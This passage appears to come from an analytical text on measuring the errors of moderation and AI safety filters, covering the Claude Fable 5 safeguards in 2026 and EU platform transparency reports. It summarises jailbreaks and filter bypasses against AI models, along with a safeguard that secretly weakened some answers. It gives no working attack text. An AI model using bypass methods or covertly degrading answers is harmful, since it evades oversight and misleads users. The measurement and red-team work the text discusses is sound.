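The small change in misses is harder to measure than the large change in wrongful blocks. If reviewers label 500 posts from each group, both estimates have a 95% margin of error of about 100 posts. The new filter might then add no misses, or it might add 200 and remove only 1,800 wrongful blocks. In the second case, the switch is worthwhile only if a miss is less than nine times as bad as a wrongful block. Labeling all 4,000 posts would remove the sampling error and take less than seven hours at the speed of the annotator in Wei and colleagues' Reddit study.

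Reviewers shouldn't know which filter flagged a post, because they may trust the one they are used to. Even when they don't know, a mistake in their rulebook can make the better filter look worse. For example, if the new filter recognizes a coded threat that reviewers were never taught, they will label its correct flags as wrongful blocks.

If other stages can also block a post, the company should compare final outcomes instead of flags. Suppose another stage would catch 400 of the 600 violations that only the old filter flags, and already catches 300 of the 500 that only the new filter flags. Switching filters then causes 200 new misses and prevents 200 others, so the total number of misses doesn't change.

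### Misses that both filters share

The review shows that the new filter misses 100 more violations than the old one, but not how many either misses in total. Suppose reviewers also sample the posts that both filters flag and estimate that 4,000 of those are violating. The old filter then catches 4,600 violations and the new one 4,500. If C is the number that both miss, recall is:

old filter: 4,600 / (5,100 + C)

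new filter: 4,500 / (5,100 + C)

If C is zero, recall is 90% for the old filter and 88% for the new one. If C is 4,900, the figures are 46% and 45%. The new filter's recall is always 97.8% of the old one's, because C cancels out of the ratio.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they give the definitive test only to patients who tested positive on at least one of two cheap tests. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, cite a 2001 paper by Pepe and Alonzo for the general result that checking only positives identifies the ratio of the two tests' recalls, but not the recall of either test.

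Guan and Zhou study a similar design in basketball. After close games, the National Basketball Association reviews every foul that referees called in the last two minutes and in any overtime, but it lists uncalled contact only when its reviewers consider it important. The reports for 223 games listed 591 correctly called fouls and 170 missed ones. Referees therefore called at most 78% of true fouls (591 of 761), because any unlisted misses would lower the share. Guan and Zhou trace this kind of upper limit to a 2003 paper by Kosinski and Barnhart.

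To get an actual estimate, one has to know what share of the misses is on the list. If that share is κ, then:

recall = catches / (catches + known misses / κ)

Referees called 68% of true fouls if the reports listed 60% of the missed ones, and 58% if the reports listed 40%. Assuming that every uncalled contact was a foul gives a lower limit of 2.4%, which is too low to be useful.

In the filter example, the list of the new filter's misses comes from the old filter. This list is likely to be short if both filters were trained on the same labels. The company can estimate C only by auditing the 990,000 posts that neither filter flagged. If C is 4,900, estimating it to within 20% would take a simple random sample of about 19,000 labeled posts.

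### Running every stage after a block

A pipeline normally stops processing an item once a stage blocks it. If stage 1 blocks an item, the log doesn't show whether stage 2 would have blocked it too, so the effect of removing stage 1 is unknown, as it was for the filter in the GPT-5.5 biology tests.

The company can fill this gap by running every stage on a random sample of items while still enforcing the first block. For each sampled item, it records each stage's decision and the item's chance of selection. It can then see how often each stage is the only one to catch a violation, and whether a stage has stopped working.

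SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, tested with different safeguards switched on. With OpenAI's external biology filters off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them, so testing only the complete pipeline would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even with the filters off.

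In a pipeline that uses escalation, the company should also send a random sample of cleared items to the later stages. In Anthropic's shadow run, the second model examined 5.5% of traffic, so giving it a random 1% of the remaining exchanges would increase its workload by only about 17%. Reviewers could then check the exchanges that the probe cleared but the second model flagged.

For a blocked request to an AI assistant, the model has to write an answer that no user will see, and the company may need to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

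### Stage-level figures for OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI reports the recall of its two-tier monitor for GPT-5.6, in which a topical classifier passes conversations to the safety reasoner, only for the two tiers combined:

| Topic | Recall on prompts | Recall on responses | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor missed 5.2% of the biology examples. The topical classifier may not have passed these to the safety reasoner, or the reasoner may have judged them acceptable. An engineer would need to know which before trying to improve the monitor.

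The figures suggest that checks on prompts and checks on responses tend to miss the same examples. Overall recall is higher than recall on either prompts or responses, so it presumably counts an example as caught if the monitor flags either one. If so, and if all three figures come from the same examples, independent checks would have missed about 1.3% of the biology examples and 5.1% of the cybersecurity ones. The monitor actually missed 5.2% and 19.4%, which implies correlations between the two checks of about 0.4 and 0.8. In cybersecurity, checking prompts added less than one percentage point to what checking responses caught.

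These examples are deliberately difficult. They include borderline cases from real traffic, invented cases, and conversations that OpenAI's investigators had found, so recall measured on them doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. OpenAI gives no wrongful-block rate for the monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-tier design. It also gives separate figures for the model's own refusals, which are a stage too:

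| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone: safe response to severe biology prompts | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Model alone: safe response to dual-use biology prompts | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Model alone: no needless refusal of harmless biology prompts | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| With safeguards, SecureBio's test: refused requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| With safeguards, SecureBio's test: allowed harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

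Both tests show fewer misses and more wrongful blocks. In SecureBio's test, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from about 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI's and SecureBio's prompts differ, so the table can't show how much of the change came from the model rather than the filters around it. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less correlated, but figures for each layer alone can't confirm that this worked.

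### Resetting the thresholds

When an upstream filter changes, the same downstream score can correspond to a different chance that an item is violating. Suppose 10% of the items that reach stage 2 are violating, and the company considers a miss and a wrongful block equally bad. It should then block items that score above the point where the chance of a violation is 50%.

A better upstream filter then lowers the violating share of items reaching stage 2 to 2%. If the score distributions for violating and acceptable items stay the same, an item at the old threshold now has only a 16% chance of being violating. Stage 2 will wrongly block too many items unless the company raises the threshold. If the upstream filter gets worse instead, and the violating share rises to 30%, an item at the old threshold has a 79% chance of being violating. Stage 2 will then pass many items that it should block.

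The calculation multiplies the odds that an item is violating by a factor that depends only on the item's score. At the threshold score, odds of 1 to 9 become even, so the factor is 9. The same score raises odds of 1 to 49 to only 9 to 49.

In practice, stage 2 scores usually shift as well. A better upstream filter removes mostly obvious violations, and the ones left tend to score lower at stage 2. The company should therefore run the new filter and stage 2 together in shadow mode, label a sample of items that score near the stage 2 threshold, and use the labels to reset the threshold.

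Other data are a poor substitute for the traffic a stage will actually receive. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems in their table to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, one flagged 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. For the two-stage version without a probe, they set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier testing, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. A recall target makes sense for a stage that only escalates, because no later stage can catch what it misses.

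### Certified miss rates

Before release, a company may want a guarantee that a filter's miss rate is below a target, such as 5%. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that provides one for filters that consist of a general language model with written instructions. The method tests each version of the instructions on labeled attacks that were not used to write it, and calculates an upper confidence limit for its miss rate. Among the versions whose limit is below the target, it chooses the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

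For example, if a filter misses 5 of 300 attacks, its measured miss rate is 1.7% and its 95% upper limit is about 3.5%. If the company tests 20 versions, the best result may be partly luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by 20, which raises the upper limit for the same result to about 5%.

This correction works only if the company has written all the versions before testing any of them. If it rewrites the instructions after seeing the results, it gradually fits them to the test set. Jawad and colleagues also developed a method for this situation that gives the program rewriting the instructions only limited information about the test results. On four data sets, the filters they selected stayed within the target miss rate on fresh test examples.

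The guarantee holds only if the labeled attacks are independent random draws from the attacks the filter will face. Attacks that the old filter caught do not qualify, because they leave out the kinds it missed. A random sample of traffic would qualify, but if 0.1% of items are violations, the company would have to label about 300,000 items to find 300. The guarantee no longer applies if people change their behavior after release. Reviewers also have to recognize every kind of attack, because the guarantee does not cover kinds they overlook.

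### Partial release

In a partial release, the company gives the new filter to a random share of users while a comparison group keeps the old one. Both groups experience the same news events and seasons, so these can't explain a difference between them. The company should assign whole accounts at random, because a user who moved between filters could retry a blocked post.

This is the first step at which the new filter's decisions take effect. Violations that only the old filter would have caught are now published, and other users can report them. People whose posts only the new filter blocks can appeal. The company can also see whether users retry, give up or overload the appeals team.

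A partial release can easily fail to detect a change in misses. Suppose that in the earlier example both filters miss another 4,900 violations and wrongly block another 2,000 posts. If 5% of wrongful blocks lead to a successful appeal and users report 10% of misses, a million posts in each group would give, on average:

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals | 220 | 125 |
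| Confirmed reports of misses | 540 | 550 |

The difference in appeals is about five times its standard error, so the company will almost certainly notice it. The difference in reports is less than a third of its standard error, so the company would need about 85 million posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if reports come in clusters. The disagreement review could measure the same 100 extra misses with 4,000 labels.

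The two groups can also affect each other. Users in the comparison group see and report posts by people who have the new filter, so the company should sort reports by the author's group. Someone who discovers what the new filter lets through may tell others, but the test often ends before this happens. A trial of a more permissive filter, like the random release of blocked items, is unsuitable where missing a harmful item could be catastrophic.

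### Monitoring and rollback

The company should decide before release which results would make it switch back to the old filter. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away bad figures after announcing the new one. The rule should specify the measure, the limit, the period and the person who can act on it. It needs separate limits for wrongful blocks and misses, since appeals can easily fall while misses rise.

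Checking every day increases the risk of a false alarm. If each of 14 independent daily checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in two weeks is 51%. The company can set a stricter daily limit or use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks. If it switches back to the old filter, it must also restore any downstream thresholds that it reset for the new one.

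A filter can also get worse without being changed, because its traffic changes. Its block rate may not reveal this, since missed violations don't change the number of blocks. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) instead monitor estimates of how likely each decision is to be wrong. They train two small probes on the filter's internal activations, one for items it passed and one for items it blocked. A sequential test raises an alarm if too many decisions look doubtful compared with normal traffic. Separate probes help distinguish a rise in misses from a rise in wrongful blocks.

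Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama-Guard-3, an openly available safety classifier. They added items from one of ten harm categories that the probes had not seen in training, gradually increasing their share of traffic from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, the filter had received roughly 400 added items. In 90 runs without added items, the monitor raised 14 false alarms. A simpler monitor that tracked only the filter's scores also detected all 100 changes, typically at 13.4%, and raised no false alarms.

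Neither result shows that a monitor can detect rare violations. In the million-item pipeline, a decline in stage 1 raised final misses from 40 to 80. That change is several thousand times smaller than the one in this test.

After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu label fresh items and retrain the probes, which can also overrule the filter's decisions. They accept the update if neither recall nor the wrongful-block rate is more than 5 percentage points worse than before the change in traffic. Within a limit of 1,500 labels, 79 of 100 cases passed. Measured recall improved in only 44 of those 79, and the median change across all 79 was a gain of 1.4 points. Each recall estimate had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so some cases may have passed or failed by chance.

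The method requires access to the filter's internal activations, which a company that rents a filter from a supplier usually won't have. It also assumes that a change in errors shows up in the probes' estimates. The tests used simulated traffic changes. In another test, Sandoval and Topcu added several harm categories one after another and treated each accepted change as the new baseline. Two of the five sequences ended with a new category that raised no alarm, so there was no audit to show whether the change was harmless. A company that uses such a monitor therefore still has to label a random sample of passed items on a fixed schedule.

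## Claude Fable 5's filters from June to August 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and changed its safeguards three times in the next two months. The figures it announced each measure something different:

| Date | Change | Figure announced | Figure missing from the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Visible fallbacks, mainly for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Under 5% of sessions | Share of fallbacks that were wrongful |
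| June 9 | Hidden weakening of answers on frontier AI development | About 0.03% of traffic | Wrongful interventions and misses |
| By June 11 | Visible fallback instead of the hidden weakening | None | Share of traffic now affected |
| June 30 | New cybersecurity filter after a reported bypass | Over 99% of uses of that technique blocked | Increase in wrongful blocks |
| August 7 | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Change in misses |

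The model was also offline from June 12 to July 1 because of US export controls, so any comparison of fallbacks before and after the June 30 change is also a comparison of launch week with July.

### Under 5% of sessions

At launch, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. It had tuned the filters conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and it expected them to catch some harmless requests. Users could easily spot wrongly flagged requests from the notices, but the notices didn't reveal harmful requests that the filters missed.

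The 5% is a flag rate per session, not per request. If each session contains 20 requests, and each request has an independent 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 5% of sessions will have at least one fallback. Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of queries in its shadow run, which would amount to about 1% of sessions of that length.

Most biology and chemistry requests triggered a fallback, so a biology student could see one in nearly every session, while a programmer might never see one.

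Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model refused 0.01% of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects when tested through the API, the interface for developers. Mythos 5, which is the same model without these filters, refused 0.03%, so the filters evidently added no refusals that this test could detect. Either the test contained very few questions of the kind the filters block, or it did not count a prompt as refused if Opus answered it. In both cases, the 0.01% does not show how often the filters interrupted harmless work.

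The same block can also do more harm in one product than in another. In Anthropic's apps, Opus automatically answers instead. The API returns a refusal with a stated reason unless the developer has turned on the fallback.

### Fallbacks in benchmark scores

Companies and researchers who test new models ran into the filters immediately. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how they dealt with flagged questions. Some counted the answer from Opus, some counted the block as a failure, and some separated out the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. The choice could change a score enormously:

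| Test | Opus answers counted | Blocks counted as failures | Fable 5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions (run by Vals AI) | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Vals Index, a mix of tasks (run by Vals AI) | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second by the first method and 94th by the second. Only a blocked question can be marked right under the first method and wrong under the second, so the filters must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. These are graduate-level exam questions from a published benchmark, and few if any can be dangerous. The benchmark therefore also tested for wrongful blocks, and was much more informative about them than the share of sessions. The Vals Index fell by only 0.22 points, so someone who looked only at the overall score would have missed the problem.

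On Agents' Last Exam, Opus sometimes took over partway through a task, and the pass rate on those tasks was 17.6%. That rate and the two scores in the table imply that Opus took part in about 15% of the tasks. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%, so the two figures probably measure different things. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it scored well above Opus 4.8 (15.8%) and slightly below GPT-5.5 (23.8%).

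Leaving out flagged tasks also skews the results, because the filters flag tasks by topic. A score for Fable 5 alone measures its performance on a test with much of the biology and cybersecurity removed.

The right method depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing an app should count the answers from Opus, since users get those answers. A developer who uses the API without the fallback should count blocks as failures. Neither score measures what a person could do with the model after getting past its filters. Measuring that requires testing Mythos 5, which outside testers generally couldn't do.

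Anthropic's own results show a smaller effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 88% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 fell back to Opus in 20.9% of the trials. If those trials had been typical and Opus had performed as it did alone, Fable 5 would have scored about 87%. The actual score was lower, possibly because the flagged tasks were harder or because Opus does worse when it takes over another model's unfinished work. With only 445 trials, the difference could also be due to chance. Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because the cybersecurity filter blocks the benchmark's central task, rebuilding a program from its compiled form.

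An automated test can miss a fallback that is visible to a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus's work.

Anthropic's data storage policy prevented some outside testing of the model. The company requires all traffic to the model to be stored for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and partly to find false positives. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to test the model on its private questions because they would be stored.

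### The hidden safeguard

Besides cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, Fable 5's safeguards covered frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic at first used no fallback in this fourth area. The original system card, which Willison quotes, lists three ways Anthropic could make the answers worse: changing the prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or applying a small set of additional trained weights.

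Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up AI development, especially by developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A filter would also restrict the people most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". A visible safeguard takes longer, the company argued, because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Willison (2026) reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

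The first part of this argument is sound. Someone who sees a block can reword the request and try again, so the filter has to be broad enough to catch rewordings too, and a broader filter will usually stop more harmless requests. Anthropic's automated attack on its own cybersecurity filter retries in this way, returning to an earlier point in the conversation after each block. Someone who gets a weak answer without being told that a filter was triggered doesn't know whether to try again.

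But Anthropic published no figure for those false positives, and outsiders had no practical way to measure them. Tests on harmless prompts usually count refusals, so they would have scored a weakened answer as normal. Benchmark testers couldn't have picked out the affected tasks, since there was no refusal or switch to record. Only Anthropic could have audited the flagged requests.

Critics objected that users could not tell a weakened answer from a normal one. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that they felt a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user it won't. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion".

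In the system card, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, and expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If all the affected traffic came from organizations that accounted for 0.1% of total traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to 30% of their requests, or 3% if they were large users with 1% of total traffic. A company in that group could have been basing decisions on many deliberately weakened answers.

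By June 11, Anthropic had apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to send these requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. The notice made wrongful blocks visible to users and easy to separate in tests. It also gave feedback to people trying to avoid the filter, which Anthropic had wanted to prevent. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

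That warning fits Anthropic's original argument, but no published figures show how many wrongful blocks the change added. The system card's revised description omits the 0.03% estimate and doesn't replace it.

### Misses before and after the bypass

Before launch, Anthropic and several outside groups looked for misses in the cybersecurity filter. The results in Anthropic's system card depend heavily on how hard the tester tried:

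- On a benchmark that asks a model to exploit known software flaws, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts.
- One outside partner sent harmful single requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none.
- An automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns and could rewind after a block, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards were 57% and 73%.
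- The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single requests within a few hours. In about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a complete long one.

The filter missed 0.7% of attempts, if an attempt counts as caught whenever the filter flags any part of it. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model could do some of the work first. For long tasks, companies should report how far the model got before the block as well as whether a block occurred.

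The partner's zero and the institute's jailbreak are consistent, because a filter can stop every known technique and still fail against one that a skilled team develops to beat it. Neither test is enough to calculate a miss rate for real traffic, because nobody knows how many real attackers are that skilled.

Within three days of launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the demonstration. It concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

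### The deliberate safety margin

Whether that bypass was a miss depends on whether a miss means getting any blocked request past the filter or only a harmful one. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. With this margin, the filters still block a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is. The margin also limits what weak jailbreaks can do, because a technique that gets a little past the filter may reach only the harmless requests near its edge.

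A margin should include a request with probability p of being harmful if a miss is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a wrongful block. That threshold is 99 times for a request with a 1% chance of being harmful and 999 times for one with a 0.1% chance. If a fallback does a tenth as much harm as a refusal, the margin can include requests about a tenth as likely to be harmful.

Anthropic places the reported bypass inside this margin. The filter let through something it was set to block, but the company considers the result very unlikely to be harmful. Measuring errors against the filter's intended boundary makes the bypass a miss and the blocks in the margin correct. Measuring them against actual harm makes those blocks wrongful, and the bypass would probably not count as a miss. Either standard can be useful, but mixing them makes a filter look better or worse than it is.

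The new filter that Anthropic announced on June 30 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is recall on one technique, measured against the intended boundary. It doesn't measure recall on other techniques or on requests that are actually dangerous. It also applies only to single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Repeated blocks might draw attention to the account first, and Anthropic says the answers that do get through may be too vague to help an attacker.

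Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no rate. Users could see these wrongful blocks because each one triggered a notice and a switch to Opus 4.8. By the company's account, the change added wrongful blocks to stop something that did little harm. The change might still be worthwhile if the filter also stops more dangerous variants of the technique, but the 99% figure doesn't measure that.

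### The August biology update

On August 7, Anthropic announced that a new biology filter had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the rules for what the filter should block, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the filter on new data. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes, still triggered fallbacks.

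The decrease in wrongful blocks is almost certainly real, since most people's biology questions are harmless. Fallbacks also became less of a drawback for users because flagged requests now went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

There is much less evidence on misses. Anthropic reports that it verified the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" allows for some misses, and the main text gives no rate.

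If the update cut fallbacks by 85%, it can have added no misses among the requests the launch filter flagged only if at least 85% of those fallbacks were wrongful. Suppose the launch filter produced 1,000 fallbacks on some set of traffic and the new one produces 150 on the same traffic. If Anthropic wanted to block 200 of the original 1,000 requests, the new filter must miss at least 50 of them, because it flags only 150. If Anthropic wanted to block only 100, the new filter could catch all of them or miss every one. It is plausible that at least 85% of the original fallbacks were wrongful, given how broad the launch filter was, but this needs checking.

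The 30-day storage rule should let Anthropic check this by reviewing stored requests on which the two filters disagree. If reviewers labeled a random 300 of the requests that only the old filter flags and found none that the new filter should have blocked, the 95% upper limit on the share wrongly allowed would be 1%, or about 8 or 9 of the 850 fallbacks removed.

### Recall in a later system card

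Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that later Fable models, including Fable 5.2, still have cybersecurity and biology filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports on cybersecurity misses by measuring recall on a set of harmful examples. It describes the filters as fully saturating the test, meaning they catch all or nearly all of the examples. It also shows that Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5 did. Publishing both measurements makes it much harder to present a weaker filter as a more precise one.

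A saturated test doesn't rule out misses on other requests, and it can't show whether the next filter is better, since the score has no room to rise.

In a separate test on requests to find software vulnerabilities, Anthropic drew the examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. This is a practical way to collect rare requests, but measured recall will be too high if the blocking filter tends to miss the same requests as the probes.

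Wrongful blocks fell partly because the policy changed. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need to do. Because the new policy permits some requests that earlier filters would have stopped, a lower block rate on defensive work doesn't necessarily mean the filter has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

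The card has no matching section on how much harmful biology content the filters catch. It describes Fable 5.1's biology safeguards as the same ones Anthropic deployed with Fable 5, so the recall published for cybersecurity can't supply what the August announcement left out.

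## Reading published error rates from platforms

Anthropic could choose which figures to publish about Fable 5. Large social platforms have less freedom in the EU, where the law requires them to report how accurate their automated moderation is, though it leaves them a lot of choice in how to calculate that. Five questions help with any published error rate:

- Which stage does it describe: one filter, human reviewers, or the whole pipeline after appeals?
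- What is it a share of: all posts, removed posts, appealed removals, or a test set?
- Who judged which decisions were wrong, and by what standard?
- Did the company pick the checked items at random, or did users pick them by appealing?
- Does the company report the other kind of error for the same items and period?

### What EU law requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to describe their automated moderation and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official EU language.

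Neither article defines accuracy. Wei and colleagues argued that the term should mean precision and recall, because wrongful blocks interfere with freedom of expression and misses leave discriminatory content online. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) later introduced a reporting template with separate fields for accuracy, precision and recall. Very large platforms first had to use the template for the second half of 2025.

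The template covers some of the five questions. Platforms must give separate figures for each classifier and describe how they calculated them. They must also publish the number of complaints, the number of decisions they reversed, and a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of views.

The template asks for recall "for automatically removed content", but taken literally, that is always 100%, because a removed item can't be a miss. A platform therefore has to include some violations that its automated systems didn't remove, and the template doesn't specify which. If it adds only violations that its staff removed, the result is the share of removals that were automated. If it also audits the posts it left up, the result is much closer to true recall.

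Published error rates usually judge decisions against the platform's own rules, so a platform can change its error rate by rewriting those rules. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and conditions, and 1% concerned content reported as illegal.

### Complaints, re-review and verbal descriptions

Agarwal and colleagues identify three kinds of accuracy indicator that the law allows. A platform can report how many decisions were upheld after users complained, re-review a sample of removals, or describe its accuracy in words. A statement that a filter is "highly accurate and regularly monitored" would count as the third kind, though it is too vague for any count of errors to contradict.

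Complaint-based rates improve when a platform grants fewer appeals. Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 automated removals, of which 100,000 are wrong:

| | 100,000 appeals, 30,000 granted | 100,000 appeals, 15,000 granted | 50,000 appeals, 15,000 granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed removals upheld | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| All removals not overturned | 97% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Precision from random re-review | 90% | 90% | 90% |

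The second column of figures shows the platform after it has become stricter about appeals, and the third shows it after it has made the appeal form harder to find. In both cases, at least one complaint-based rate improves even though the platform has corrected 15,000 fewer mistakes. Only random re-review gives the true precision of 90%, provided the reviewers are right.

TikTok's reports show how much the choice of denominator can matter. In its first DSA report, TikTok (2023) defined accuracy as the share of appealed videos and ads that it did not reinstate, which was about 94% for September 2023. In the next report, TikTok counted every decision that it "upheld or maintained", which seems to include decisions that nobody appealed, and accuracy rose to 98.6%. The second report also covered more kinds of automated action. TikTok disclosed both changes, but a reader who saw only the two percentages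 could easily conclude that the filters had improved.

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025 but did not explain how TikTok had calculated it. For the second half, the first period under the new template, TikTok reported 91.8%. The apparent error rate rose from 0.8% to 8.2%, most likely because the method changed. Removals also rose, from 27.8 million to about 112 million, so the two accuracy figures probably also cover different sets of decisions.

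Social Media Today reports around 104 million removals for the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automated. Each percentage point of precision in the automated removals therefore represents almost a million uploads.

The Commission's February 2026 count of almost 50 million reversed decisions in two years is good evidence that platforms make many wrongful decisions. But the Commission gives no total number of decisions, so the count can't be converted to an error rate. The count also combines platforms that may have very different records.

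Agarwal and colleagues also note that the DSA requires platforms to report results but not to set a target beforehand, so a platform can publish a poor figure without breaking any promise. They propose that platforms publish a target for a defined group of removals, set independently of appeals. Because a platform might choose an easy target, they suggest requiring it to publish the one it uses internally.

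### The first harmonized reports

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports that eight large platforms filed under the new template. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own. The last is a calculation from those three:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
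|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

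If all three measures come from the same set of items, they determine what share of that set was violating:

violating share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

Each result is the share of decisions that were wrong divided by the number of wrong decisions per violating item. The results are approximate because some platforms rounded their figures heavily.

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its systems caught only about half of the violations. YouTube's systems caught about one violation in 670. If they had removed nothing, accuracy would still have been 98.9%.

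YouTube's reported recall is hard to believe for its whole pipeline, since YouTube also reported taking about 30 million moderation actions on user content on its own initiative. It may have counted violations that another stage removed as misses, or made a mistake in the report.

TikTok's recall is much higher than Facebook's, but the two figures probably measure different things. About 96% of the items behind TikTok's figures must have been violating, so the figures can't cover everything people upload. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems "actioned 93.8% of all violating content without human review" in the same period, which matches TikTok's recall figure. TikTok therefore seems to have calculated recall by dividing the violations it removed automatically by all the violations it removed. The 93.8% leaves out violations that nobody found, as does Meta's figure for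 violations found before anyone reports them.

Facebook's figures are consistent with a sample in which violations are rare, as they are in ordinary traffic. Its recall of 52% may look poor because Facebook searched harder for violations it had missed. A regulator who ranked the platforms by recall could penalize the platform with the more informative measurement.

Snapchat's reported recall (95%), precision (94%) and accuracy (84%) can't all describe the same decisions. For every 100 violating items, its systems would miss 5 and wrongly remove about 6 others. That makes about 11 errors in at least 106 decisions, so accuracy would be at least 89%, even after allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged results from several classifiers, in which case the formula doesn't apply. The same could be true of other platforms, so the last column is a reason to ask how they calculated their figures,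 but it can't replace that information.

The breakdown by language was also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Figures by country are a poor substitute because they can combine several languages, as Belgium's would with Dutch, French and German.

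Overall figures can hide a language in which a filter barely works. If a filter catches 95% of violations in most languages but only 20% in one that accounts for 5% of violations, its overall recall is still 91%. Even a complete report wouldn't reveal this problem in Arabic or Turkish, which many people in the EU speak, because neither is an official EU language.

### Checking reports against other records

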